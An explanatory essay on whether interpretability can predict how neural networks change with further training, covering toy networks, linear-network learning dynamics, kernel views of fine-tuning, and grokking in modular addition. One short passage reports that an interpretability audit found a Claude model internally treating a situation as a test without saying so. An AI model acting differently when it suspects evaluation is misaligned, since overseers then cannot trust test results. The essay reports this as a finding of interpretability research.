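# Can mechanistic understanding of a model predict what it becomes after further learning?

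## What it means to predict a model's future from its internals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. They set how strongly each of the network's simple units, the artificial neurons, affects the units after it. Training changes the weights. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, they start out random. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), training then makes trillions of tiny adjustments to them as the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. They usually then train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which they call fine-tuning.

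A neural network learns its abilities in training instead of having them written in by hand, so researchers have to study its internals to work out how it produces its outputs. This branch of AI research is called mechanistic interpretability. Most of it examines a network at one moment, usually the end of training. But a network often changes after that. It may go through more training, pick up a task from examples in its prompt, or keep changing while people use it. The question is whether someone who knows how a network works today can predict what it will be able to do later and how it will tend to behave.

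In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the researcher Naomi Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. Someone might find a neuron that becomes active when the model is about to write French, and even get more French by increasing its activity, without learning why the model came to work this way. Saphra thinks the "why" matters a great deal for predicting the model's behaviour.

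### What researchers look for inside

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity across its neurons when it processes that input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this way, such as a sentence being in French. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activity, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of many neurons' activity is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what came after it.

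To find out whether a network represents some property, such as whether a sentence is in French, researchers often use a linear probe. They record the network's activity on thousands of labeled sentences and fit a weighted sum of it to separate the French sentences from the rest. If the sum also works on new sentences, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use ablation. They switch a component off, or replace its activity with something uninformative, and see what the network can no longer do.

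Ablation can also mislead. Saphra points out that if a neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model, switching it off may damage the model's French even if the neuron isn't "for" French in any useful sense. Her other example is more relevant to forecasting. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers intervened during training to prevent such neurons from developing, performance improved. Anyone who had assumed, as is natural, that the network needed these neurons would have predicted that performance would get worse.

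### The rule that turns one state into the next

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, which researchers call the loss. It also needs the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write out the basic step of training, which in words is:

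new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the next data

Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

The rule already yields a forecast of a very short-sighted kind. Suppose the next step uses one training example, and somebody wants to know what it will do to the network's answer on a different question. Barez and colleagues show that, to a first approximation:

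change in loss on the question ≈ −learning rate × (gradient on the question · gradient on the training example)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the example will help with the question, and if it is negative, the example will hurt. We can compute this total before the step, using only the current weights and the two pieces of data. But the step changes both the weights and the gradients, and over a long run the errors of the approximation compound.

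So the next state depends on the current weights, the coming data and the learning rule. A checkpoint of the weights alone may not be enough to determine it, because training for large models mostly uses more elaborate rules than the plain one above. The popular optimiser Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which help set the size and direction of the next step.

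The remaining factor is chance, which enters through the random starting weights and the order of the data. Its influence seems to shrink as training goes on. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues (2020) restarted training from different checkpoints, each time with different random noise. Runs from early checkpoints could end in quite different solutions, while runs from later ones tended to end in solutions connected by a straight line through the space of weights with no notable rise in loss, a sign that the outcome had become stable. Saphra likewise says that small events early in training can push a model somewhere from which it does not recover. Forecasting from an early checkpoint is therefore harder in principle, and researchers usually compare runs with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements) to find out how much harder.

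### Same behaviour, different future

The smallest network in which internals matter for the future has two weights in a row. Its output is y = w₁·w₂·x. The target is y = x and the only training example is x = 1, so the product of the two weights ought to become 1. If the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the gradient has these two entries:

for w₁: (w₁w₂ − 1) × w₂

for w₂: (w₁w₂ − 1) × w₁

Network A, with weights (0, 0), and network B, with weights (0, 1), both output zero for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. In network A both entries of the gradient are −1 × 0 = 0, so the weights never change and A never learns. In network B the entry for w₁ is −1 × 1 = −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step raises w₁ from 0 to 0.1, and the output rises with it. After the second step the weights are 0.19 and 1.009, and the output is about 0.19 and keeps rising towards 1.

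This is because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. A weight can move only if its partner is not zero, and in network A both are zero, so neither can move. This internal fact determines the network's later behaviour without affecting its present behaviour.

What a network becomes depends on its future training data and its optimiser as well as its internals. If network B is trained on the target y = −x, its first step lowers w₁ to −0.1 instead of raising it. If the target is y = 0, B's output is already correct and its weights don't change. Someone with a perfect description of B but no knowledge of the coming data could not predict which will happen. The prediction that A stays at zero also assumes the plain update rule. If A's optimiser still carries a running average of gradients from earlier training, that average can move the weights off zero, and A can then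 learn.

### Running the training is not understanding it

A trivial way to predict what a network will become is to copy its weights, the optimiser state, the data in their exact order and the random seed, then run the training on the copy. The prediction is perfect apart from small rounding differences between machines. However, it takes as much computation as the training itself, holds only for that dataset, and leaves the person who ran it with no better understanding of the network.

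An explanation has to add something to this, either by giving the answer with less computation or by holding for many possible datasets, including ones that nobody has collected yet. An explanation of the two-weight network can do both. One line of algebra shows that network A's gradient contains a factor of zero for every input and target, so under plain gradient descent A will never learn any rule of the form y = c·x.

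For network B the calculation is slightly harder. When the steps are small, each step changes w₁² and w₂² by almost exactly the same amount, so w₂² − w₁² stays very close to its starting value of 1. The weights stop changing when w₁w₂ = c. Solving these two equations gives final weights of about 0.79 and 1.27 for c = 1, or about 1.25 and 1.60 for c = 2, without running the training. It is far from obvious that such shortcuts exist for networks with billions of weights, but without something like them, using mechanistic understanding to predict the result would just be a slow way of running the training.

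### What one may forecast, and what a forecast has to beat

A forecast is a statement about a model's later state that someone commits to before the later learning takes place. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs comes from looking back over saved checkpoints, so that evidence does not meet this definition.

Forecasts also differ in what they are about. The simplest question is whether an ability will appear at all, as with networks A and B. Another is when it will appear, which one can get badly wrong even when sure that the network will learn it. A third is which components will carry out the ability. A forecast can be wrong about this and right about the first two, because the components that carry out an algorithm sometimes change during training while the algorithm stays the same. A fourth is how far the ability will generalise. A network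 that has learned to add the pairs of numbers in its training set may or may not be able to add new pairs. The last is what else will change, since fine-tuning on one task can alter a model's behaviour in areas the new data didn't cover. This last kind of forecast may well be the most important for safety, but it is hard even to list the possible changes in advance.

Other methods can forecast a model's future with less effort than examining its internals. One can extrapolate from the model's current behaviour, reason from the training data alone, or do a pilot run, which is a short or small training run used to predict the result of the full one. Pilot runs have a respectable record. Biderman and colleagues (2023), in work that Barez and colleagues summarise, tried to forecast which training passages a large model would memorise by using smaller models and partly trained checkpoints of the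 same model. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and used the size of that shift to predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

A forecast from internals should be judged by whether it beats behavioural tests and pilot runs. In the toy network, behavioural tests cannot tell A from B, but a single-step pilot run can, with almost no compute, so the algebra adds little. It adds more for a network C with weights (0.001, 0.001) and the original target. C's output starts at one millionth. With a learning rate of 0.1, it stays below 0.01 for the first 48 steps, passes one half at step 72 and is above 0.9 by step 83. A pilot run of 40 steps would end with an output of about 0.002, which any coarse test would score as a failure to learn. Someone who reads the weights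 can predict the later rise, because each step multiplies both weights by about 1.1 while they are small, and at that rate a thousandfold growth takes a little over 70 steps.

### How much anyone can read in late 2026

A person can fully understand a network with two weights, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Its developer knows the exact value of every weight but lacks a description much shorter than the weights that explains what they do.

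The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed mainly to split networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. One reason Lindsey gives for Anthropic's change is the need to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models, meaning how well their aims and conduct match what their developers intend.

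The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes the whole field in similar terms. Detailed analysis of the largest models takes substantial resources and is sometimes intractable, and current tools fall far short of the coverage and robustness needed for a complete understanding. Explanations also become outdated as training continues. A probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another because the network's representations drift.

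Part of the difficulty is that networks contain connections that look meaningful but do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study these connections in a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer. They argue that even with a perfect list of features, large weights can join features that never occur together in real data, because the network has to represent its features in a space with too few dimensions. This complicates forecasting, since a connection that is inactive on today's data may become active on the data of the next training run.

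Another worry is that interpretability methods can produce false positives. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found, using the standard statistics of the day, that parts of its brain "responded" to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks, where probes, ablation-style causal analyses and other common tools can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Plausibility is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. A successful forecast would be much stronger evidence, so forecasting matters even to someone who only wants to understand the model as it is.

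Some researchers are much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (October 2026) proposed the working hypothesis that individual neurons are mostly legible. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, and only about 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

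However, a model can be hard to understand as a whole even when each of its parts is easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons a model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Both sides could be right, because even if every one of those neurons had a clear job, a person studying the largest model would still face nearly 300,000 of them for each token.

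Other tools describe a model's activity as a whole instead of breaking it into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to turn the model's internal activity into a written description and another copy to rebuild the activity from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so. Such findings are useful for understanding the current model, but they don't predict how further training will change it.

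Still, a forecast may not need complete understanding. We can predict that network A will never learn just by knowing that both of its weights are zero and why that prevents learning. A large model may have similarly decisive facts, and few enough of them that searching for them is worthwhile.

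## Linear networks, where learning can be calculated in advance

In a linear network, every neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Stacking several layers adds nothing to what the network can compute, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Training is still complicated, because the layers' weights multiply one another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a formula for the whole course of training in an idealised case, so one can calculate before training begins what the network will have learned at any later moment.

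### Splitting the data into modes

A later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), uses the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, everything a linear network can learn from the data is in one table, which records how strongly each input goes with each output. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, or modes. Each mode links one weighted combination of inputs to one weighted combination of outputs, with a strength s.

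One mode here separates animals from plants. It has positive weights for the canary, the salmon and the ability to move, and negative weights for the oak, the rose and having roots. Other modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree, and are weaker because they account for less of the data.

Modes normally compete for the same hidden neurons (the ones between input and output). Saxe and colleagues avoid this by choosing starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. Gradient descent then keeps the modes apart, and each one behaves like the two-weight network of the previous section with s as its target. Call the mode's weight into the hidden layer p and its weight out of it q, so that its learned strength is a = pq. For small steps,

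τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start out equal they stay equal, so p² + q² = 2a and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is what the network still has to learn. The factor 2a means that a mode grows in proportion to what is already there, so a mode near zero grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off at s. If its strength at the start is a₀, the solution is

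a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

### What the formula forecasts

A mode reaches half its final strength (a = s/2) at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches half strength at about 1.33τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. At time 2τ, the strong mode has reached 98 per cent of its final strength and the weak one only 5 per cent. With a₀ = 0.0001, the weak mode takes about 4.6τ to reach half strength.

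The order in which the modes are learned therefore depends mainly on the data. A weak mode that starts at 0.001 would be learned first only if the strong mode started below about three billionths. The present weights affect the delay only logarithmically, so a start ten times smaller delays the weak mode by just 1.15τ. Scoring the network on right answers reveals neither the order nor the delay while its outputs are near zero. A very precise measurement of the outputs could recover a₀, but not s, which is in the training data.

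The formula assumes infinitely small steps. For network C from the previous section, where a₀ is one millionth and τ is 10 steps, it predicts half strength at step 69. The actual step was 72.

The architecture also matters. Saxe and colleagues show that in a network with a single layer of weights, every mode closes its gap at the same rate, whatever its strength. Starting from zero, all the modes reach half strength at about 0.69τ. So a one-layer and a two-layer network, like networks A and B earlier, can produce the same outputs now and still develop quite differently with further training.

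Extrapolating from the two-layer network's behaviour can also give a wrong forecast. Partway through training, its output for "can fly" rises when the input is the salmon, and later falls again. It rises because the network has learned that the salmon is an animal, and one of the animals flies, but has not yet learned the mode that separates birds from fish. Extending the curve from that moment would miss the fall, while the formula predicts both the rise and the fall. Saxe and colleagues prove that this rise and fall never happens in the one-layer network.

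To test the formula without the special starting weights, Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks with small random weights. They also simulated networks whose neurons apply tanh, a nonlinear function that flattens out for large inputs. The formula approximated both reasonably well, though they warn that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

Whether a deep linear network learns its strongest modes first also depends on the learning rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the Muon optimiser that makes each update equally strong in all of its directions. Under this rule, the network does not learn its modes one by one.

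### Networks that barely change their features

There is a second case in which training becomes calculable, and here the neurons can be nonlinear. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that in a very wide network, with starting weights of a conventional size, each weight has to move only a tiny amount because so many weights contribute to the output. The network then stays close to a linear approximation around its starting point:

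output ≈ starting output + (gradient of the output at the start · change in the weights)

The previous section used a dot product of two gradients to predict the effect of a single step. The neural tangent kernel is a table of such dot products, one for every pair of inputs, but with gradients of the output instead of the loss. If these gradients hardly change during training, the table hardly changes either, so it can be computed before training and used to predict the entire run.

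Suppose there is one training example, whose entry with itself is 4, and a test question whose entry with that example is 2. Each training step then changes the network's output on the question half as much as its output on the example. If training raises the example's output from 0 to 1, the question's output rises by 0.5. With many examples, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations, known as kernel regression, whose solution predicts the network's answers to questions it has never seen.

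Researchers call this regime "lazy" and the one in which features change "rich". Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in which the same 200-neuron network, trained to imitate a three-neuron network, can learn in either regime. When its output is multiplied by a small factor, its weights grow and cluster around the directions of those three neurons. The weights barely move when the factor is large, although the error still falls. A lazy network learns by reweighting the features it already has, which is why the result of its training is much easier to calculate.

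### Does this describe the fine-tuning of language models?

A pretrained language model already has many useful features, so fine-tuning might be lazy even though pretraining is not. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 examples per class, using RoBERTa-base, a small model by today's standards. On 12 of the tasks, kernel regression using the model's gradients from before fine-tuning performed comparably to fine-tuning. On a film-review task with 16 examples per class, kernel regression scored 88.3 per cent and fine-tuning scored 89.0.

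It did much worse at sorting questions by type, with 56.0 per cent against 80.3. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt caused the gap. The film-review prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word such as "great" or "terrible", which is what the model had done in pretraining, while the prompt for the question task was just a colon. In their theory, the model needs to change little when the prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining.

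Good scores alone don't show that fine-tuning follows the kernel, so the paper also checked the training itself. Eight tasks passed consistently, but the bar was fairly low, since the linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The check also used the fine-tuned weights, so only the kernel regression, which needs just the starting model and the training data, could have served as a forecast.

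Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make fine-tuning more predictable by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On the film-review task, a strong penalty reduced the gap between the real model's outputs and the linear model's from 2.79 to 1.71, but accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.3 per cent. A moderate penalty gave a gap of 2.30 and an accuracy of 91.2 per cent. Weak penalties widened the gap, to as much as 3.40.

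They also tried a forecast that needs no training. From 32 training examples they computed the kernel's condition number, which is roughly the ratio between the learning speeds in its fastest and slowest directions. With one choice of trainable weights, the condition numbers for four datasets were about 2,320, 451, 39 and 10. Accuracies after fine-tuning were 73.3, 83.6, 88.2 and 89.5 per cent, which matched the predicted order. But anyone who knew the usual scores on these datasets could have predicted the same order. The condition number was far less informative within a single dataset. On IMDb film reviews it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49 and 89.56 per cent.

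Work on newer models has found kernels that change only a little. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel grows or shrinks during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean no change of direction). The similarity could be this high even if the kernel changed in its weaker directions, where a rare new ability might be. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 samples and found that it changed only slightly under reinforcement learning, and less than under ordinary fine-tuning on examples. However, a model in reinforcement learning produces its own training data during training, so even a fixed kernel would not be enough to calculate the outcome in advance.

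### Where the two solutions stop working

The deep linear network changes its features, but its output is always a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't learn even a rule as simple as "one or the other but not both". The fixed kernel covers nonlinear functions but leaves out feature learning, and as Simon and colleagues note, it often overestimates how many examples a network will need.

Both approaches can fail when the learning rate is large. In the linear formula, a higher rate only makes τ shorter, but gradient descent can't settle on a mode of strength s once the rate exceeds 1/s, because each step overshoots. For s = 3, the limit is one third. In the kernel regime, larger steps can move the weights far enough that the gradients change. Malladi and colleagues suspect that, on a news-sorting task the kernel could solve, the learning rate that worked best for fine-tuning took the model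 outside the kernel regime.

### The order in which nonlinear networks learn

Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple things first. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, collects evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complicated statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks just learn whatever patterns are most common, and that in natural data these happen to be simple. Explanations based on simplicity and on frequency would give different forecasts for a dataset whose most common pattern was complicated.

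Recent theory tries to calculate the order and timing of learning. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long a deep network stays on its first plateau, the early stretch when the loss hardly falls. The time is inversely proportional to the overall correlation between inputs and target, which is measurable from the data. It also depends on how many layers start with small weights. Making those weights ten times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.001, lengthens the plateau by about half if there are two such layers, tenfold if there are three and a hundredfold if there are four. In the paper's setting, which has a single output, several features leave the plateau together, so the one-by-one order of the linear network is not universal.

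Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace a two-layer nonlinear network with equations for a handful of numbers. The equations predict, for example, that the network will need about 1.4 times as many training steps to learn the product of two different inputs as to learn the square of one, other things being equal, and this held in experiments. For targets built up in stages, the network's actual loss fell in a series of drops at roughly the predicted times. The match surprised Turnbull and colleagues, who had not derived their equations from the network by rigorous approximation. The equations are less accurate on tasks where individual neurons specialise strongly, because they do not represent individual neurons.

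*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual neurons in two-layer networks with very small starting weights. It divides them into active neurons and dormant ones, which contribute almost nothing to the output. Each dormant neuron has a utility, which measures how well its output matches the error left by the active neurons. During a plateau, the dormant neurons turn towards directions of higher utility and slowly grow. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active, and the loss drops as the active neurons readjust. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of every dormant neuron, and the cycle repeats.

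The theory predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. In one test, a network was trained on addition that wraps round after 20, as on a clock with 20 hours. The input for each number was a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with magnitudes 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order. The loss should start at 6.56 and fall to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero, according to the formula of Kunin and colleagues. Halving a wave's magnitude makes the minimum wait before the network learns it eight times as long, if the dormant neurons are the same size.

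To get exact times, however, they had to run their simplified process numerically from the network's own starting weights, which partly amounts to running the training. They have proved that the process matches gradient descent for only one especially simple type of linear network. For deeper networks, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established that training proceeds through such plateaus from beginning to end.

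The waves' unequal magnitudes also made it easy to predict the order in which the network would learn them. In the more usual version of this task, each number has its own input unit, which gives all the waves the same magnitude. The data then don't determine which waves the network learns first, so a forecast has to be based on its starting weights.

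## Modular addition, a network understood in full

Modular addition is the wrap-round addition from the previous section. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on sums that wrap round at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. Each number had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes just before 8. They then worked out from the trained network's weights how it did the sums. Researchers understand very few trained networks this well, so this one is a good test of how much of a network's development such understanding can predict.

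There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test questions, as a network that had memorised its answers would. Its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022, called it grokking.

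Grokking is hard to forecast from behaviour. At epoch 5,000 the network's training and test losses had long been flat, and anyone extending the curves would have predicted no change.

### How the network does the sums

The network represents each number as a rotation, like that of a clock hand that moves k/113 of a full turn for every unit, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The number a turns the hand through the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Turning the hand by a and then by b leaves it where a + b would. Because 113 units bring the hand back to where it started, sums that differ by a multiple of 113 leave it in the same position, as addition modulo 113 requires.

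The input weights convert a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. The attention layer, which brings information about the two numbers together, and the 512 neurons after it then combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights score each possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), using a third identity of the same kind. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

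With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make 112/113 of a turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and summed their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4.

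Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of five such cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the part of the output that this account leaves out was hurting performance overall.

### Following the circuit through training

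To see when the circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change gradually while an ability forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when all but the five key frequencies are removed from its output, which measures how well the circuit works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only those five are removed. Removing them has little effect on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, but makes a network that relies on the circuit perform much worse.

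The training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that only weights that keep earning their place stay large. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases:

- **Memorisation** (to epoch 1,400): the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting the data without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400): the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
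- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000): weight decay removes the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly drops.

The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the circuit has formed, once the memorised answers stop interfering with it.

The restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss does, but Nanda and colleagues calculated it using the five frequencies they had found in the finished network. Someone looking at the network at epoch 5,000 would have had 56 frequencies to choose from, so the early fall doesn't show that the drop in test loss could have been predicted. The paper also tracks how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which can be measured without knowing which ones the finished network will use. This concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was also falling. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general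 way to predict when the transition will happen.

### Why memorising gives way

A theory of why the network stops relying on memorised answers can make predictions even if the progress measures can't. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that two circuits compete inside the network, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the general rule. Both get every training example right, but they differ in how large their weights must be to produce logits of the same size.

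A circuit is efficient if it can give the right answer a high score with a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Even when every training answer is correct, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. This pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. If one circuit reaches the same confidence as another with a smaller norm, gradient descent can lower the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other.

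This produces grokking only if the generalising circuit is both more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables. Each table's strength was the product of two weights. One weight started at zero, as in network B from the first section, and the size of the other set how fast the strength grew. The simulation grokked when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. When that table was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, it fell without delay.

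A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer to any new training example, so the weight norm it needs stays the same as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, so it needs more and more norm to keep its outputs equally confident. Memorising should therefore need less norm than computing the rule when there are only a handful of examples and more when there are thousands, with a critical dataset size in between at which the two need the same norm. The strength of weight decay should not change this critical size, which depends only on which circuit needs less norm.

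### Predictions that came before the experiments

Varma and colleagues first tested the claim about parameter norm. To get networks that only memorise, they trained on random answers, where there is no rule to find. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95 per cent of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same score, but the generalising ones did not. The norms of both kinds varied a good deal between random seeds.

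The more surprising prediction was that grokking could reverse. Suppose a network that has already grokked continues training on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size. Memorising so few examples takes smaller weights than computing the rule, so the network should slowly lose the rule, even though the rule still gives the right answer for every remaining training example. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking, and to their knowledge nobody had reported it before.

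It happened as predicted. The researchers trained networks on the full dataset and then on subsets of various sizes, with various strengths of weight decay. As the subsets got smaller, the final test accuracy dropped sharply from very high to near zero. The curves of accuracy against subset size were almost identical for different strengths of weight decay. The same pattern appeared in further experiments on many other tasks.

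This is a real forecast, and a better one than anyone could have made from the network's behaviour. A grokked network scores 100 per cent on everything, and the usual reason neuroscientists and engineers expect forgetting, that new material overwrites the old, does not apply when the training data only shrink. A pilot run on a small subset would also have revealed ungrokking, but only to someone who had thought of trying it. However, the forecast came from a theory about this kind of network, not from the weights of any particular one. The theory implies that a threshold exists and identifies what should leave it unchanged, but it has no formula for the threshold's location, which varies from seed to seed.

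The theory's prediction is much less firm for datasets close to the critical size. Either circuit may take over completely, or a mixture of the two may last, in which case test accuracy should rise late and stop partway. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking and looked for it with 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, a little above their estimate of the threshold. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended at partial accuracy, which was 83 per cent in the example they show. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. They guess that many of the partial runs would have done the same with more training, so it is not clear that these mixtures last.

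### What remained unpredicted

The theory does not predict which frequencies a network will learn from a given seed. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others and that the starting weights determine which set gradient descent finds, but they leave the question open. They also can't predict how long the delay before generalisation will last. It grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and they do not yet know why, or why the generalising circuit is slower to develop.

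Grokking without weight decay is a more serious problem for the theory. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay). Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though usually after longer training. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is therefore incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent is also mildly biased towards efficient circuits, and that this bias adds to the effect of weight decay.

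*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows another way grokking can happen, in a model simple enough to solve. One faint input feature always gives the correct label. Hundreds of other features are random, but some happen to match the labels in the training sample, and the model fits these accidental matches quickly. The weight on the useful feature is a product of two weights, so it grows along the same kind of S-shaped curve as a mode in a linear network. The fainter the feature, the longer this growth takes. The model can therefore fit most of its training data long before it generalises, even without weight decay. Too much weight decay stops it from learning the useful feature at all.

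In simulations with 400 examples and 360 random features, the formula for the delay agreed with the observed times. However, the useful feature is already present in the input, whereas a network that learns modular addition has to construct its waves, and the formula doesn't cover how long that takes.

### Forecasts of the delay

Several papers from 2026 claim to predict when a network will grok, or at least to give early warning. Each claim is stronger if its threshold was fixed before the runs it is supposed to predict.

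*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly the activity in the network's last hidden layer spreads over the available directions. This measure, spectral entropy, is 1 if the spread is perfectly even and 0 if all the variation lies in one direction. It falls during training as the activity concentrates on a few waves. In ten runs of addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network grokked.

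The paper treats an entropy of 0.609 as a critical threshold and reports that every run crossed it before generalising, by 1,020 steps on average. But 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking over those same ten runs, so the threshold was set afterwards. The runs also can't all have crossed it before grokking. Their entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, and a run that groks at 0.654 while its entropy is still falling has not yet reached 0.609. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 within a short window.

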